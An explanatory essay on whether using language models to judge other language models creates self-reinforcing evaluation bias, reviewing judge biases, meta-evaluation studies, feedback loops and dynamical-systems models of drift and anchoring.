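# Does using language models to evaluate language models pull evaluation toward a shared bias?

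## Language models as judges and the uses of their verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of other models. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to compare chatbots, check the work of software agents and choose training examples for new models. The system or output being judged is the candidate, and the score, ranking or decision it receives is the verdict. Because verdicts on current candidates help shape future ones, some researchers suspect that a judge's preferences could reinforce themselves.

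A judge is an ordinary model with a particular prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the model receives the material to evaluate, together with instructions and criteria, and generates an evaluation. The same model can therefore write answers and grade them with no further training.

Verdicts come in a few formats. For a pointwise score, the judge receives one answer, such as an explanation of why ice floats, and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. For a pairwise preference, it receives two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of a news article, and picks the better one or declares a tie. For a rubric verdict, it checks an answer against written criteria, such as whether a reply to a person with chest pain tells them to call an ambulance. Rubric grading has reached health care, where, according to *Screening LLM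 Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), experts write the criteria and models apply them.

Language models came into use as judges because many requests, such as one for a travel essay, have no answer key that a program could mark against. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, and two good essays may share very few. People can grade essays, but they are slow and must be paid. A model grades one in seconds, and Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, puts the cost of a verdict at about a tenth of a US cent with a cheap model and 1.5 cents with the best-performing of the expensive frontier models.

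### The 2023 study and what followed

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of LLM judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, also judged the pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

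Those figures don't show that GPT-4 judges better than people. Suppose each person picks the majority's favourite 89% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree in about 81% of cases, and a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a person in 89%. On this simple model, GPT-4's 85% is close to that 89% but below it. Counting ties and order-dependent verdicts as well lowers agreement on the first part of each question to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people.

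Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4, when judging answers to ten mathematics questions, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem on its own and was then given that solution as a reference.

Judges have improved since then, but unevenly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o from 2024 matched people on 83% of the comparisons that people had not called ties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026 matched them on 85%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same two models scored 67% and 96%. Newer judges are much better at identifying correct answers but only slightly better at matching human preferences. This is roughly what one would expect if people's disagreements with each other limit how often a judge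 can match them. Skill at one task is also a poor predictor of skill at the other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### What agreement with people certifies

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample, which is called meta-evaluation. They are testing how closely the judge matches the human standard, meaning the judgments that suitably qualified people would give. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reviews the usual measures, which are correlation with human scores, agreement with human pairwise preferences or pooled human labels, and similarity between the judge's ranking of systems and the human ranking.

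*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, is a typical case. Annotators labelled 300 answers from one system, GPT-5.2, as correct or incorrect, and the judge agreed with them on 92.67%. This is good evidence that the judge grades GPT-5.2 well, but much weaker evidence that it grades other systems equally strictly, which a comparison between systems requires. The developers also compared their judge with four other models, but this check cannot reveal an error that all five share.

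A lenient judge can score high on agreement with people when most of the outputs it grades are correct. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports an experiment in which 14 models graded feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the outputs in a sample were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people on 89% of the items (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25) while missing three quarters of the errors.

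The same two rates distort comparisons. If a share θ of a system's outputs is correct, and the judge correctly classifies a share $q_1$ of the correct outputs and $q_0$ of the incorrect ones, the system's expected pass rate is

$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

A system that is right 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 94%, and one that is right half the time gets 86%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to about 8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from samples with known labels and using them to correct the score. The correction works as long as the two rates hold for the system under test. If the judge is more lenient with some systems than with others, each system needs a separate calibration.

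Many researchers therefore prefer Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The lenient judge with 89% agreement has a κ of only 0.25. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70, so some of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

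The human raters who set the standard for judges can themselves disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed human ratings of code and of texts about code. For 45 to 50% of the commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program), the six raters' scores differed by two or more points on a five-point scale. Judges sometimes appeared to outperform people on such disputed items. But on disputed code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place gained the same apparent advantage, because sorting items by the raters' disagreement lowers those raters' measured performance. Against a fairer human baseline, the best judge from each of the three original studies fell below the human level overall.

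A high agreement rate means only that the judge seldom contradicted the labels on this kind of task, with candidates like those in the sample. It does not show which candidates the remaining errors favor, and for a ranking that can matter more than the number of errors.

### Random error and judge bias

Judge bias is a systematic difference between a judge's verdicts and the human standard that averaging over repeats does not remove. For example, a judge might depart from the human standard on 15% of comparisons. If these errors affect all candidates equally, they are random, and a few hundred more comparisons will average them out of the ranking. But if most of them favour answers with bullet points, the judge is biased, and more comparisons will only make a wrong ranking look more certain.

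*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows both kinds. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Agreement on single verdicts was low for every judge, with κ between 0.05 and 0.30, in part because each human label was one user's vote. Yet for 22 of 23 pairs of systems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reliably recover the system that voters preferred, because most of their disagreement with individual voters averaged out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna failed to recover the voters' choice on 16 of the 23 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 8. Some of those failures may be near-ties that a bigger sample would settle. They also don't show that Opus is a worse judge of quality, since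 the comparison measures only agreement with what Arena's users like.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give the distinction a formula. They treat a score as the sum of a panel's average opinion of the model, the effect of the question, the luck of the particular answer, a fixed offset for each judge (how much stricter or kinder it is than the panel) and leftover noise. Call the variances of the last four parts Q (questions), A (answers), J (judges) and E (noise). With n questions, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P, the variance of the average score is

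$$\frac{1}{n}\left(Q + \frac{A}{m} + \frac{E}{mK}\right) + \frac{J}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}.$$

The first term, for questions, answers and noise, shrinks as the test grows. The last term, for the judges' offsets, does not depend on n or m, so only adding judges reduces it. When five models graded each other on MT-Bench, with one judge and one answer per question, that term made up more than 94% of the variance, and which of three models ranked first depended on the judge. Using the whole panel brings the term to zero, but only relative to the panel's own average. The method cannot detect a bias that every judge shares, because that bias remains in the average.

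In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a majority vote of 14 judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, partly because about a tenth of the verdicts were missing or malformed. A correction that used about 200 hours of human annotation reduced it to 1.2%.

Running a judge repeatedly does not replace that kind of outside check. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost identical verdicts on every run, yet still favoured one position by more than ten percentage points.

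Four biases recur in this literature. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of content. Of the five judges Soumik tested, three favoured longer answers and one favoured shorter ones. Style bias is a preference for one way of presenting an answer, such as headings and lists over plain prose, and it was the largest bias in Soumik's tests. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Arena (2026), the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reports that LLM judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them.

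Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes much of the position bias, and more capable judges tend to have less of it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers flipped 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

### Where verdicts go

Some verdicts are used in public rankings. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues ranked 66 models using only models' verdicts. In Arena-Hard Auto, another such ranking, the judge is told to weigh several criteria. But *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between the scores on different criteria, so the ranking reflects something close to one overall impression.

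Other rankings still use human votes. On 30 July 2026, Arena (2026) added provisional scores for newly released models. These scores come from a reward model, a network trained on millions of human votes to score answers, whereas an LLM judge follows a prompt. Arena updates the scores once enough people have voted. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, the provisional and final rankings correlated above 0.98.

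Developers also use verdicts to train models. They can have a model write several answers to each request, keep the ones a judge rates highest and train the next model on those. They can also use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Arena did this in November 2026 with agents that click through an application and judge whether it works, and training on that reward alone gained 50 points on Arena's scale. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's biases may carry over to the models that learn from its labels.

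A third use of a judge's verdicts is within the system being evaluated. Gu and colleagues describe systems in which a model drafts an answer, a judge returns "modification needed" or "no modification needed", and the cycle repeats until the draft passes. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that language models can likewise both rank a search engine's results and grade that ranking.

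Finally, developers can use verdicts to train later judges. Zheng and colleagues tried training a small open model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge on human votes from Chatbot Arena. A developer without human votes could use an existing judge's verdicts instead, but the new judge would then learn the old one's systematic errors along with its sound decisions, because the labels don't indicate which verdicts are wrong.

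These uses differ in whether they create a feedback channel, a route by which verdicts change later candidates or later judges. A ranking that people only read may be wrong, but it doesn't change the next round of models. If developers release whichever version ranks highest, the ranking becomes a feedback channel. Rewards and training labels are feedback channels from the start. A judge inside a candidate system can inflate the system's score when a similar model does the outside grading, but the inflation has no reason to grow unless verdicts on the finished system guide the design of the next one. A loop requires a feedback channel, and one full pass through the loop (judge, adapt, judge again) is a generation.

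If models keep learning to score well with judges, and new judges keep learning from old ones, the working standard of quality may drift over many generations towards the judges' own preferences and stay there, even if it starts out fair. Alternatively, a judge's bias may remain a limited error that people can measure and correct.

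## The argument for a self-reinforcing bias, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that a judging loop feeds its own bias has four premises:

1. LLM judges share a bias, so their verdicts depart from the human standard in the same direction.
2. Those verdicts change later candidates or later judges.
3. Each generation moves the process further towards the bias and does not cancel it.
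4. No anchor is strong enough to stop the movement. An anchor is information from outside the loop that enters at each generation, such as fresh human judgments or answers that a program can check.

If all four hold, evaluation settles on a biased standard.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If one judge favours long answers and another favours short ones, a developer who uses both does not consistently push candidates toward either length, and premise 1 fails. Judges may not share a preference even where one would expect them to. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* tested whether judges favour models that generate text the same way they do, and two of the six judges marked such models' answers down.

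Premise 2 is the least disputed because developers openly train models on language models' verdicts. Balog and colleagues warn that training search systems on model-written labels risks circularity.

Premise 3 requires the bias to grow, not just persist. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a persistent bias but no feedback loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes one way an error could grow. If a model grades its own answers and its confidence raises the grade, training reinforces its most confident mistakes.

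Developers nearly always check something against the outside world, so premise 4 is true only if those checks are too weak or too rare to offset the push toward a shared bias.

### The co-adaptation spiral

Laura Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) gives the fullest published version of the argument, which Dietz calls the co-adaptation spiral. Dietz works on information retrieval, which covers search engines and systems that look up documents before writing an answer. The argument concerns an LLM judge that grades competing systems and is also a component of some of them, for example by reordering search results before the user sees them.

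The spiral starts when researchers validate an LLM judge through a successful meta-evaluation on systems submitted to an open challenge. Those systems do not contain LLM judges, so the result applies only to systems without them, but users tend to read it more broadly. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting LLM judges, notes that people often assume earlier studies have validated a judge and use it on new tasks without checking it again.

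Next, builders put the judge inside their systems because doing so can improve results. When researchers used UMBRELA, an LLM judge of relevance, to reorder the results of entries to a 2024 retrieval contest, several entries improved, and human assessors confirmed the gain. Dietz insists that such improvements are real.

As builders adopt the judge, the leaderboard fills up with systems that already contain something close to the evaluator, and the original certificate doesn't cover them. A system's score now depends partly on how well its internal judge predicts the external one, so a worse system can rank above a better one, and companies may deploy it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language account of the same argument, adds that the leaderboard still looks sound, so nobody notices the problem and more builders adopt the judge, which repeats the cycle.

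Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by matching keywords. Suppose researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns. BM25 then gets a perfect score, and a better search engine loses marks wherever it disagrees with BM25. The example is deliberately extreme because the evaluator and the system are identical. A builder's internal judge may use a different model or prompt from the evaluator's, and the distortion then depends on how much the two judges have in common.

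Some evaluators try to protect themselves with panels of judges, varied prompts or hidden labels. Dietz replies that builders can put all of these into their systems too, but cannot embed human judgment in the same way. This reply is the spiral argument's support for premise 4, and it is why Dietz wants fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle. The reply is more convincing for a published panel of judges, which a builder can copy, than for labels the organisers keep secret, which a builder has to guess.

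*Position* (2026), which treats evaluation scores as claims that expire, suggests that crowd ratings might stay valid for weeks and controlled human studies for months. On Dietz's account, validity depends on how widely the judge is built into systems rather than on calendar time. A certificate could last for years in a field where nobody builds the judge into a system, or lapse within one contest if everybody does.

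Of the four premises, the spiral argument supports the second best. It needs only a weaker form of the first, since the evaluator has to resemble the judges that builders use, but judges in general need not share a bias. Its support for the third is incomplete. Dietz explains why the evaluator becomes less reliable as more systems adopt judges, but once every system contains one, the error keeps growing only if builders also tune their systems more and more closely to the evaluator. The paper is a short argument from earlier experiments and does not model how far or how fast the process would go.

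Dietz also describes a knowledge ceiling, which does not depend on shared components. A judge can separate systems only by qualities that it recognises, so the best systems get similar scores even when people could tell them apart. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) had made a similar argument, that if the best available model writes the answer key, a better system looks wrong wherever the two differ. This ceiling hides progress, but it does not by itself push evaluation towards a bias. At most it supports premise 4, because a judge cannot reward an improvement it misses.

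### Meta-evaluation drift

In Dietz's steps, only the systems change, despite the word "co-adaptation". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a risk in the judges, called meta-evaluation drift. One model evaluates another, a third evaluates that evaluation, and so on, with no human judgments at any level. Such a hierarchy can become consistent with itself while moving away from what people would say. The paper gives the example of a preference for fluency over accuracy, which could grow in this way.

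For example, suppose model A scores summaries, model C reviews the scores, and a developer rewrites A's instructions whenever C flags a score. Both models slightly overrate fluent writing. When A gives high marks to a well-written summary with a wrong date, C rarely flags the score. When A marks such a summary down, C flags the score more often, and the developer makes A's instructions less strict. After several rounds, A and C may agree more with each other and less with a careful human reader.

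The drift occurs only if the developer acts on C's objections. Otherwise, A's scoring stays as it was and the hierarchy merely contains two biased opinions. Ulurmak and Kurban present the drift as a risk based on their survey of 373 studies, but they do not measure it over successive rounds.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further and argues that the circularity is inherent. It claims that when language models both produce and evaluate an answer, the evaluation only adds more evidence of the same kind, and that better models or calibration cannot fix this. This is somewhat persuasive as a claim about justification. But a verdict can be correct without being independently justified, and calibrating a judge against human labels adds the outside evidence that the paper assumes is missing. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a judge's errors to grow.

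### Outputs, standards and rankings

"Evaluation settles on a biased standard" can mean three things. Candidates' outputs may become more alike. Judges' standards may change, so that the same answer gets a different verdict than it did last year. Or the field's rankings may come to follow a judge's preferences. People who make the argument often present evidence for one of these and draw a conclusion about another.

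Consider a judge that never changes and has one bias: between two equally good answers, it picks the one with bullet points 60% of the time. A developer has a model write two answers to each request, keeps the one that the judge picks and trains the next model to write like the winners. If a share $p$ of the current model's answers has bullet points, the share in the next generation is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6.$$

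The first term covers pairs in which both answers have bullet points, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of answers with bullet points rises from 40% to 45% after one generation and 84% after ten, and it keeps approaching 100%. The outputs converge even though the judge's standard stays the same.

The bias can affect the rankings only through comparisons in which one answer has bullet points and the other does not. If the competing systems all follow the same path, such pairs make up 48% of comparisons at the start and 27% after ten generations. This bias therefore distorts the rankings less as bullet points become more common in the outputs. Readers who wanted plain prose are worse off, but the leaderboard does not show this.

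*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports an example of converging outputs. After a tool rewrote papers to suit an AI reviewer, their abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another on a standard measure of textual similarity. Some of the increase could come from the tool's style rather than the reviewer's preferences. Either way, this is evidence of a change in the papers, and the reviewer's standard may not have changed.

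A fixed standard can still become less valid. For example, a judge's mild preference for bullet points does little harm when it evaluates shopping guides, but much more when it evaluates letters of condolence. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people because the outputs it evaluates have changed.

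*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the same term differently, for a change in the judge itself, such as an unannounced model update by the provider. Li's test has the judge regularly re-score a set of items that people have already labelled. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li swapped one version of Google's Gemini for another, the test detected the change in all 60 runs. But it cannot detect the drift that Kleinkop and colleagues describe, because the items are old. A judge could score them as well as before while misjudging everything that current systems produce.

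All three events appear in the history of Perspective API, a free Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is. It is a trained classifier, not an LLM judge, but it had a similar role for a decade. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers about the tool or based on it. Developers used it to filter training text, researchers used it to label datasets, and both used it to grade the resulting models. The tool wrongly flagged a lot of African-American English as toxic, so filtering removed such text from the training data. The models' grades came from the same tool and could not reveal what the filter had removed.

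Perspective's standard also changed over time. Google retrained the tool without announcing every update, and when researchers re-scored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Re-scoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the need for updates to changing slurs and coded language, and nothing in their account suggests that the tool's earlier scores drove the retraining, as they would in a self-reinforcing loop. The case is good evidence for premise 2, since it shows that an instrument's errors can go unnoticed when a field uses it at both ends. It is weak evidence for premise 3, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence.

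### Three general replies

**Judges can improve.** This reply challenges premise 3, and also premise 1 if the improved judges lose their shared bias. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together, one to write hard tasks, one to answer them and one to judge the answers. They retrained the judge in every round, and the system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two.

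However, the judge did not learn from its own scores. It trained on pairs of answers whose ranking was known in advance. For example, an answer from the model trained to answer tasks ranked above one from the model trained only to write them. The experiment therefore shows that a loop with a changing judge can improve, but partly because one of the channels in premise 2 was removed. *RecurSE* (2026) describes the harder case, in which a judge trains on rewards it generates itself. The judge can improve, but only up to a point, and its developers need a separate monitor to know when to stop.

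**Judges often reward what people want.** If this is true of most of what a judge rewards, each generation moves towards the human standard as well as towards the bias. This is also an objection to premise 3, and Dietz accepts the observation behind it.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix used LLM judges to check short texts that tell members why they might like a title. When a judge rejected a text, its reason was sent to the model that wrote the text, which could try again up to three times. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, those who saw the explanations watched more titles that were new to them and more often went from browsing to playing something. But the comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that judge-approved texts helped, not how much the judges contributed.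 Netflix had also tuned the judges on human labels. Early gains could still be followed by losses, because developers may run out of changes that both please people and raise the judges' scores, and be left with changes that only raise the scores.

**Competition supplies outside tests.** A company will lose customers if its product satisfies a model judge but annoys them. If this anchor is strong enough, premise 4 is false. The Netflix test is one such anchor, and the team also collected about 300 new human ratings a week to catch judges that had drifted.

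Checkable tasks also allow evaluation without an LLM judge. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites Gaia2, a test of AI agents whose automatic checker compares an agent's actions with human-annotated solutions, without using an LLM. The checker reached 99% precision and 95% recall on 450 hand-labelled runs. The same paper warns that without such a component, a leaderboard's organisers have no reference for detecting drift in the judge.

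Competition works best where customers can tell that a product is bad, as film viewers usually can. But someone who asks for a summary of a long contract may never learn that it left out a clause, and an academic leaderboard has no customers. Human checks can also be weaker than they look. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* notes that reviewers under time pressure tend to approve whatever label the model proposes. A developer who then trains the judge on their corrections feeds the bias back in.

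Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. They cite an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The models made fewer and fewer substantive changes until a single outside check in the third round led them to make more. Chen and colleagues write that nobody has established how little outside information is enough in general.

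## Fixed points, attractors and self-reinforcement

How much outside information a judging loop needs depends on how it would behave without any. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that apply the same rule repeatedly, has exact terms for the possible behaviors. Two of them, "attractor" and "self-reinforcing", are easy to confuse, but a loop can have an attractor without being self-reinforcing, and vice versa.

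The state of a loop is whatever one must know at the start of a generation to work out what comes next. In a judging loop it could be the judge's standard, the share of systems that write in some style, or both. The update map F turns one generation's state into the next. Take the judge that picks bullet points 60% of the time between equally good answers. If x is the share of answers with bullet points, the update map from that example simplifies to

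$$F(x) = 1.2x - 0.2x^2.$$

A fixed point is a state that the map sends to itself. This map has two, at 0 and 1, because a judge that sees only one kind of answer has nothing to choose between. After a small disturbance, the share returns to 1 but not to 0. If 1% of answers gain bullet points in a pool that had none, the share grows to 1.2%, then 1.4%, and eventually approaches 100%. If 1% of answers lose their bullet points in a pool where all had them, the share climbs back toward 100%.

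A fixed point is stable if states that start near it stay near it, and it is an attractor if they also return to it. The starting points that lead to an attractor are its basin of attraction. Here 1 is an attractor, and its basin is every share above 0.

When the state is a single number, the slope of the map at a fixed point usually settles the matter. Near a fixed point $x^*$,

$$F(x) - x^* \approx F'(x^*)\,(x - x^*),$$

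so each generation multiplies a small deviation by the slope. If the slope lies between −1 and 1, deviations shrink and the fixed point attracts. If it lies outside that range, they grow and the fixed point repels. The slope of the bullet-point map is 1.2 − 0.4x, which is 1.2 at 0 and 0.8 at 1.

Self-reinforcement is feedback in which a small deviation causes a larger one in the same direction, so the slope is above 1. The bullet-point loop is self-reinforcing only while fewer than half of the answers have bullet points.

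A negative slope sends the state from one side of the fixed point to the other. If the overshoot grows, the loop may end in a cycle, a set of states that it visits in turn. For example, a judge might mark down a phrase once it becomes common. Developers would then drop the phrase, the next judge would stop penalising it, and the phrase would return. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a cycle of this kind in eight models that paraphrased English sentences 15 times in a row. Each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. Switching at random between prompts, or alternating between four models, did not break the pattern. The models were rewriting text, not judging it, but the result shows that a loop of language models can settle into a cycle instead of a single state.

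The slope test covers only small deviations. A contraction is a map that brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion at every step. Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that every starting point leads to it. His theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is good.

Some research on language models uses "attractor" in a weaker sense. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had a small model rewrite one sentence about music 50 times, asking for slightly more natural wording each time. Tacheny calls the average position of a run of similar sentences an attractor. By that definition, a model that returned every sentence unchanged would also have an attractor, even though it wouldn't draw different sentences together. To show an attractor in the standard sense, a study has to find that several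 different starting points converge.

### A standard that settles without reinforcing itself

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Let m be the judges' standard, such as how much credit they give for polished prose. Let h be the human standard and p the preference that the models share. In each generation the judges' standard moves a fraction k of the way towards p, and developers then mix in fresh human judgments with weight a:

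$$m' = a h + (1-a)\,[\,m + k(p-m)\,].$$

Setting m' equal to m gives the fixed point:

$$m^* = \frac{a h + (1-a)k\,p}{a + (1-a)k}.$$

This is a weighted average of the human standard and the models' preference. As an example, suppose the human standard is 0, the models' preference is 1, k is 0.2, and the judges start at the human standard.

| Anchor weight a | Slope | Standard after five generations | Fixed point |
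|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A 10% anchor leaves the judges closer to the models' preference than to the human standard. Keeping the error below 0.1 would require an anchor weight of about 0.64, because the anchor must offset the pull towards p in every generation.

Without an anchor, the standard goes from 0 to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. The bias grows in every generation, but the steps get smaller because the pull depends on how far the standard still has to move, not on how much bias has built up. The slope is (1 − a)(1 − k), which is never above 1 when a and k are between 0 and 1, so this pull model is not self-reinforcing even though the bias keeps growing. All four premises of the argument can therefore hold, and evaluation can settle on a biased standard, without any self-reinforcement.

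If a and k are both 0, then m' = m and every standard is a fixed point that is stable but does not attract other standards. If each generation then adds a small random error, as might happen when each new judge learns from a limited sample, the errors accumulate. After 100 generations, the standard is typically ten times as far from its start as one generation's error would take it. With k at 0.2 and no anchor, the standard ends up fluctuating around p, typically within 1.7 times one generation's error. A single history of a wandering standard can look like a steady drift towards a bias, but if the history could be rerun, only an attracted standard would reliably return to the area around p.

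### A style that reinforces itself

Self-reinforcement needs a different kind of map. In a second illustrative model, x is the share of systems that use one of two styles. Each new builder looks at two existing systems chosen at random and copies their style if they match. If they don't match, the builder looks at another two. The next generation's share is then

$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

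A share that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.83, and then approaches 1. A share that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.17, and then approaches 0. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope at 0.5 is 2, so a small lead doubles at first. The slope at 0 and 1 is 0, and both points are attractors. Every share below 0.5 is in the basin of 0, and every share above 0.5 is in the basin of 1.

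In this copying model, a slight early lead in one of two fields can leave them with opposite styles. The starting point has no lasting effect in the pull model, where two fields with the same anchor and the same shared preference end up with the same standard.

Page (2005) names this difference in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*. In a process with outcome dependence, what happens now depends on what happened before. In a process with equilibrium dependence, the long-run result does too. The pull model has only outcome dependence, while the copying model has both. Page warns that people who say history matters usually mean equilibrium dependence but often have evidence only for outcome dependence. For example, a researcher who shows that this year's verdicts depend on last year's judge has shown only outcome dependence. The field may still be heading for the standard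 it would have reached with a different judge.

Page also argues that increasing returns, where an option becomes more rewarding as more people choose it, are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Similarly, self-reinforcement need not produce path dependence. The bullet-point loop is self-reinforcing at low shares, but every starting share above 0 leads to 100%, so early history affects only how long it takes to get there.

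An anchor also works differently in the two models. Suppose people want none of the style that x measures, and a share a of new builders follow people's wishes instead of copying. The new map is (1 − a) times the old one. With a at 0.1, the unwanted style still has an attractor at about 0.89, and any start above about 0.57 leads to it. Once a passes about 0.17, that attractor disappears and every start leads to 0. In the pull model, an anchor weight of 0.2 would still leave the standard at 0.44. A self-reinforcing bias is therefore not always harder to correct than a steady pull, because a moderate anchor can remove it completely, whereas strengthening the anchor reduces the effect of a steady pull only gradually. But an anchor just below the 0.17 threshold may achieve little in a field that has already tipped toward the unwanted style.

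In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove results with the same contrast for a more complex loop. In this loop, users see several outputs and tend to pick the one closest to their taste. Their picks become training data for the next model, and their taste then drifts towards what that model typically produces. A judge that developers keep retraining on current outputs could take the users' place, although Wei and colleagues study human users.

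When the training data consist only of the users' picks, every possible output has a fixed point at which the model produces only that output and users want nothing else. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a lock-in of whichever output has an initial advantage, but their theorem requires one output to start with more than three quarters of the total and users' taste to start close to that output. The theorem also fails when two outputs have the same features, because the balance between them can shift and nothing pushes it back, as with the wandering standard above.

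Mixing in enough fixed reference data at each generation makes the whole update a contraction, so the model converges to the same attractor wherever it starts. The proof uses a bound on how far one round of picking can drive two different models apart. That bound is at least 6, so the proof only works if the users' picks make up less than a sixth of the training data. If users chose at random, any amount of reference data would be enough, so the amount needed may be much smaller than the proof requires. The attractor also need not match the reference data, since the users' picks still influence it.

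### Stable predictions and true ones

Since 2020, researchers have studied a closely related loop called performative prediction, in which deploying a predictor changes the data it has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. An LLM judge fits this description when it predicts what people would say about an answer and developers change their systems to raise the scores it gives them.

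Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. Retraining picks the model that does best on the data its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A performatively stable model is a fixed point of this procedure. It is the best model for the data it creates, so retraining returns it unchanged.

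Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the sharper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. The condition keeps this factor below 1, which makes retraining a contraction.

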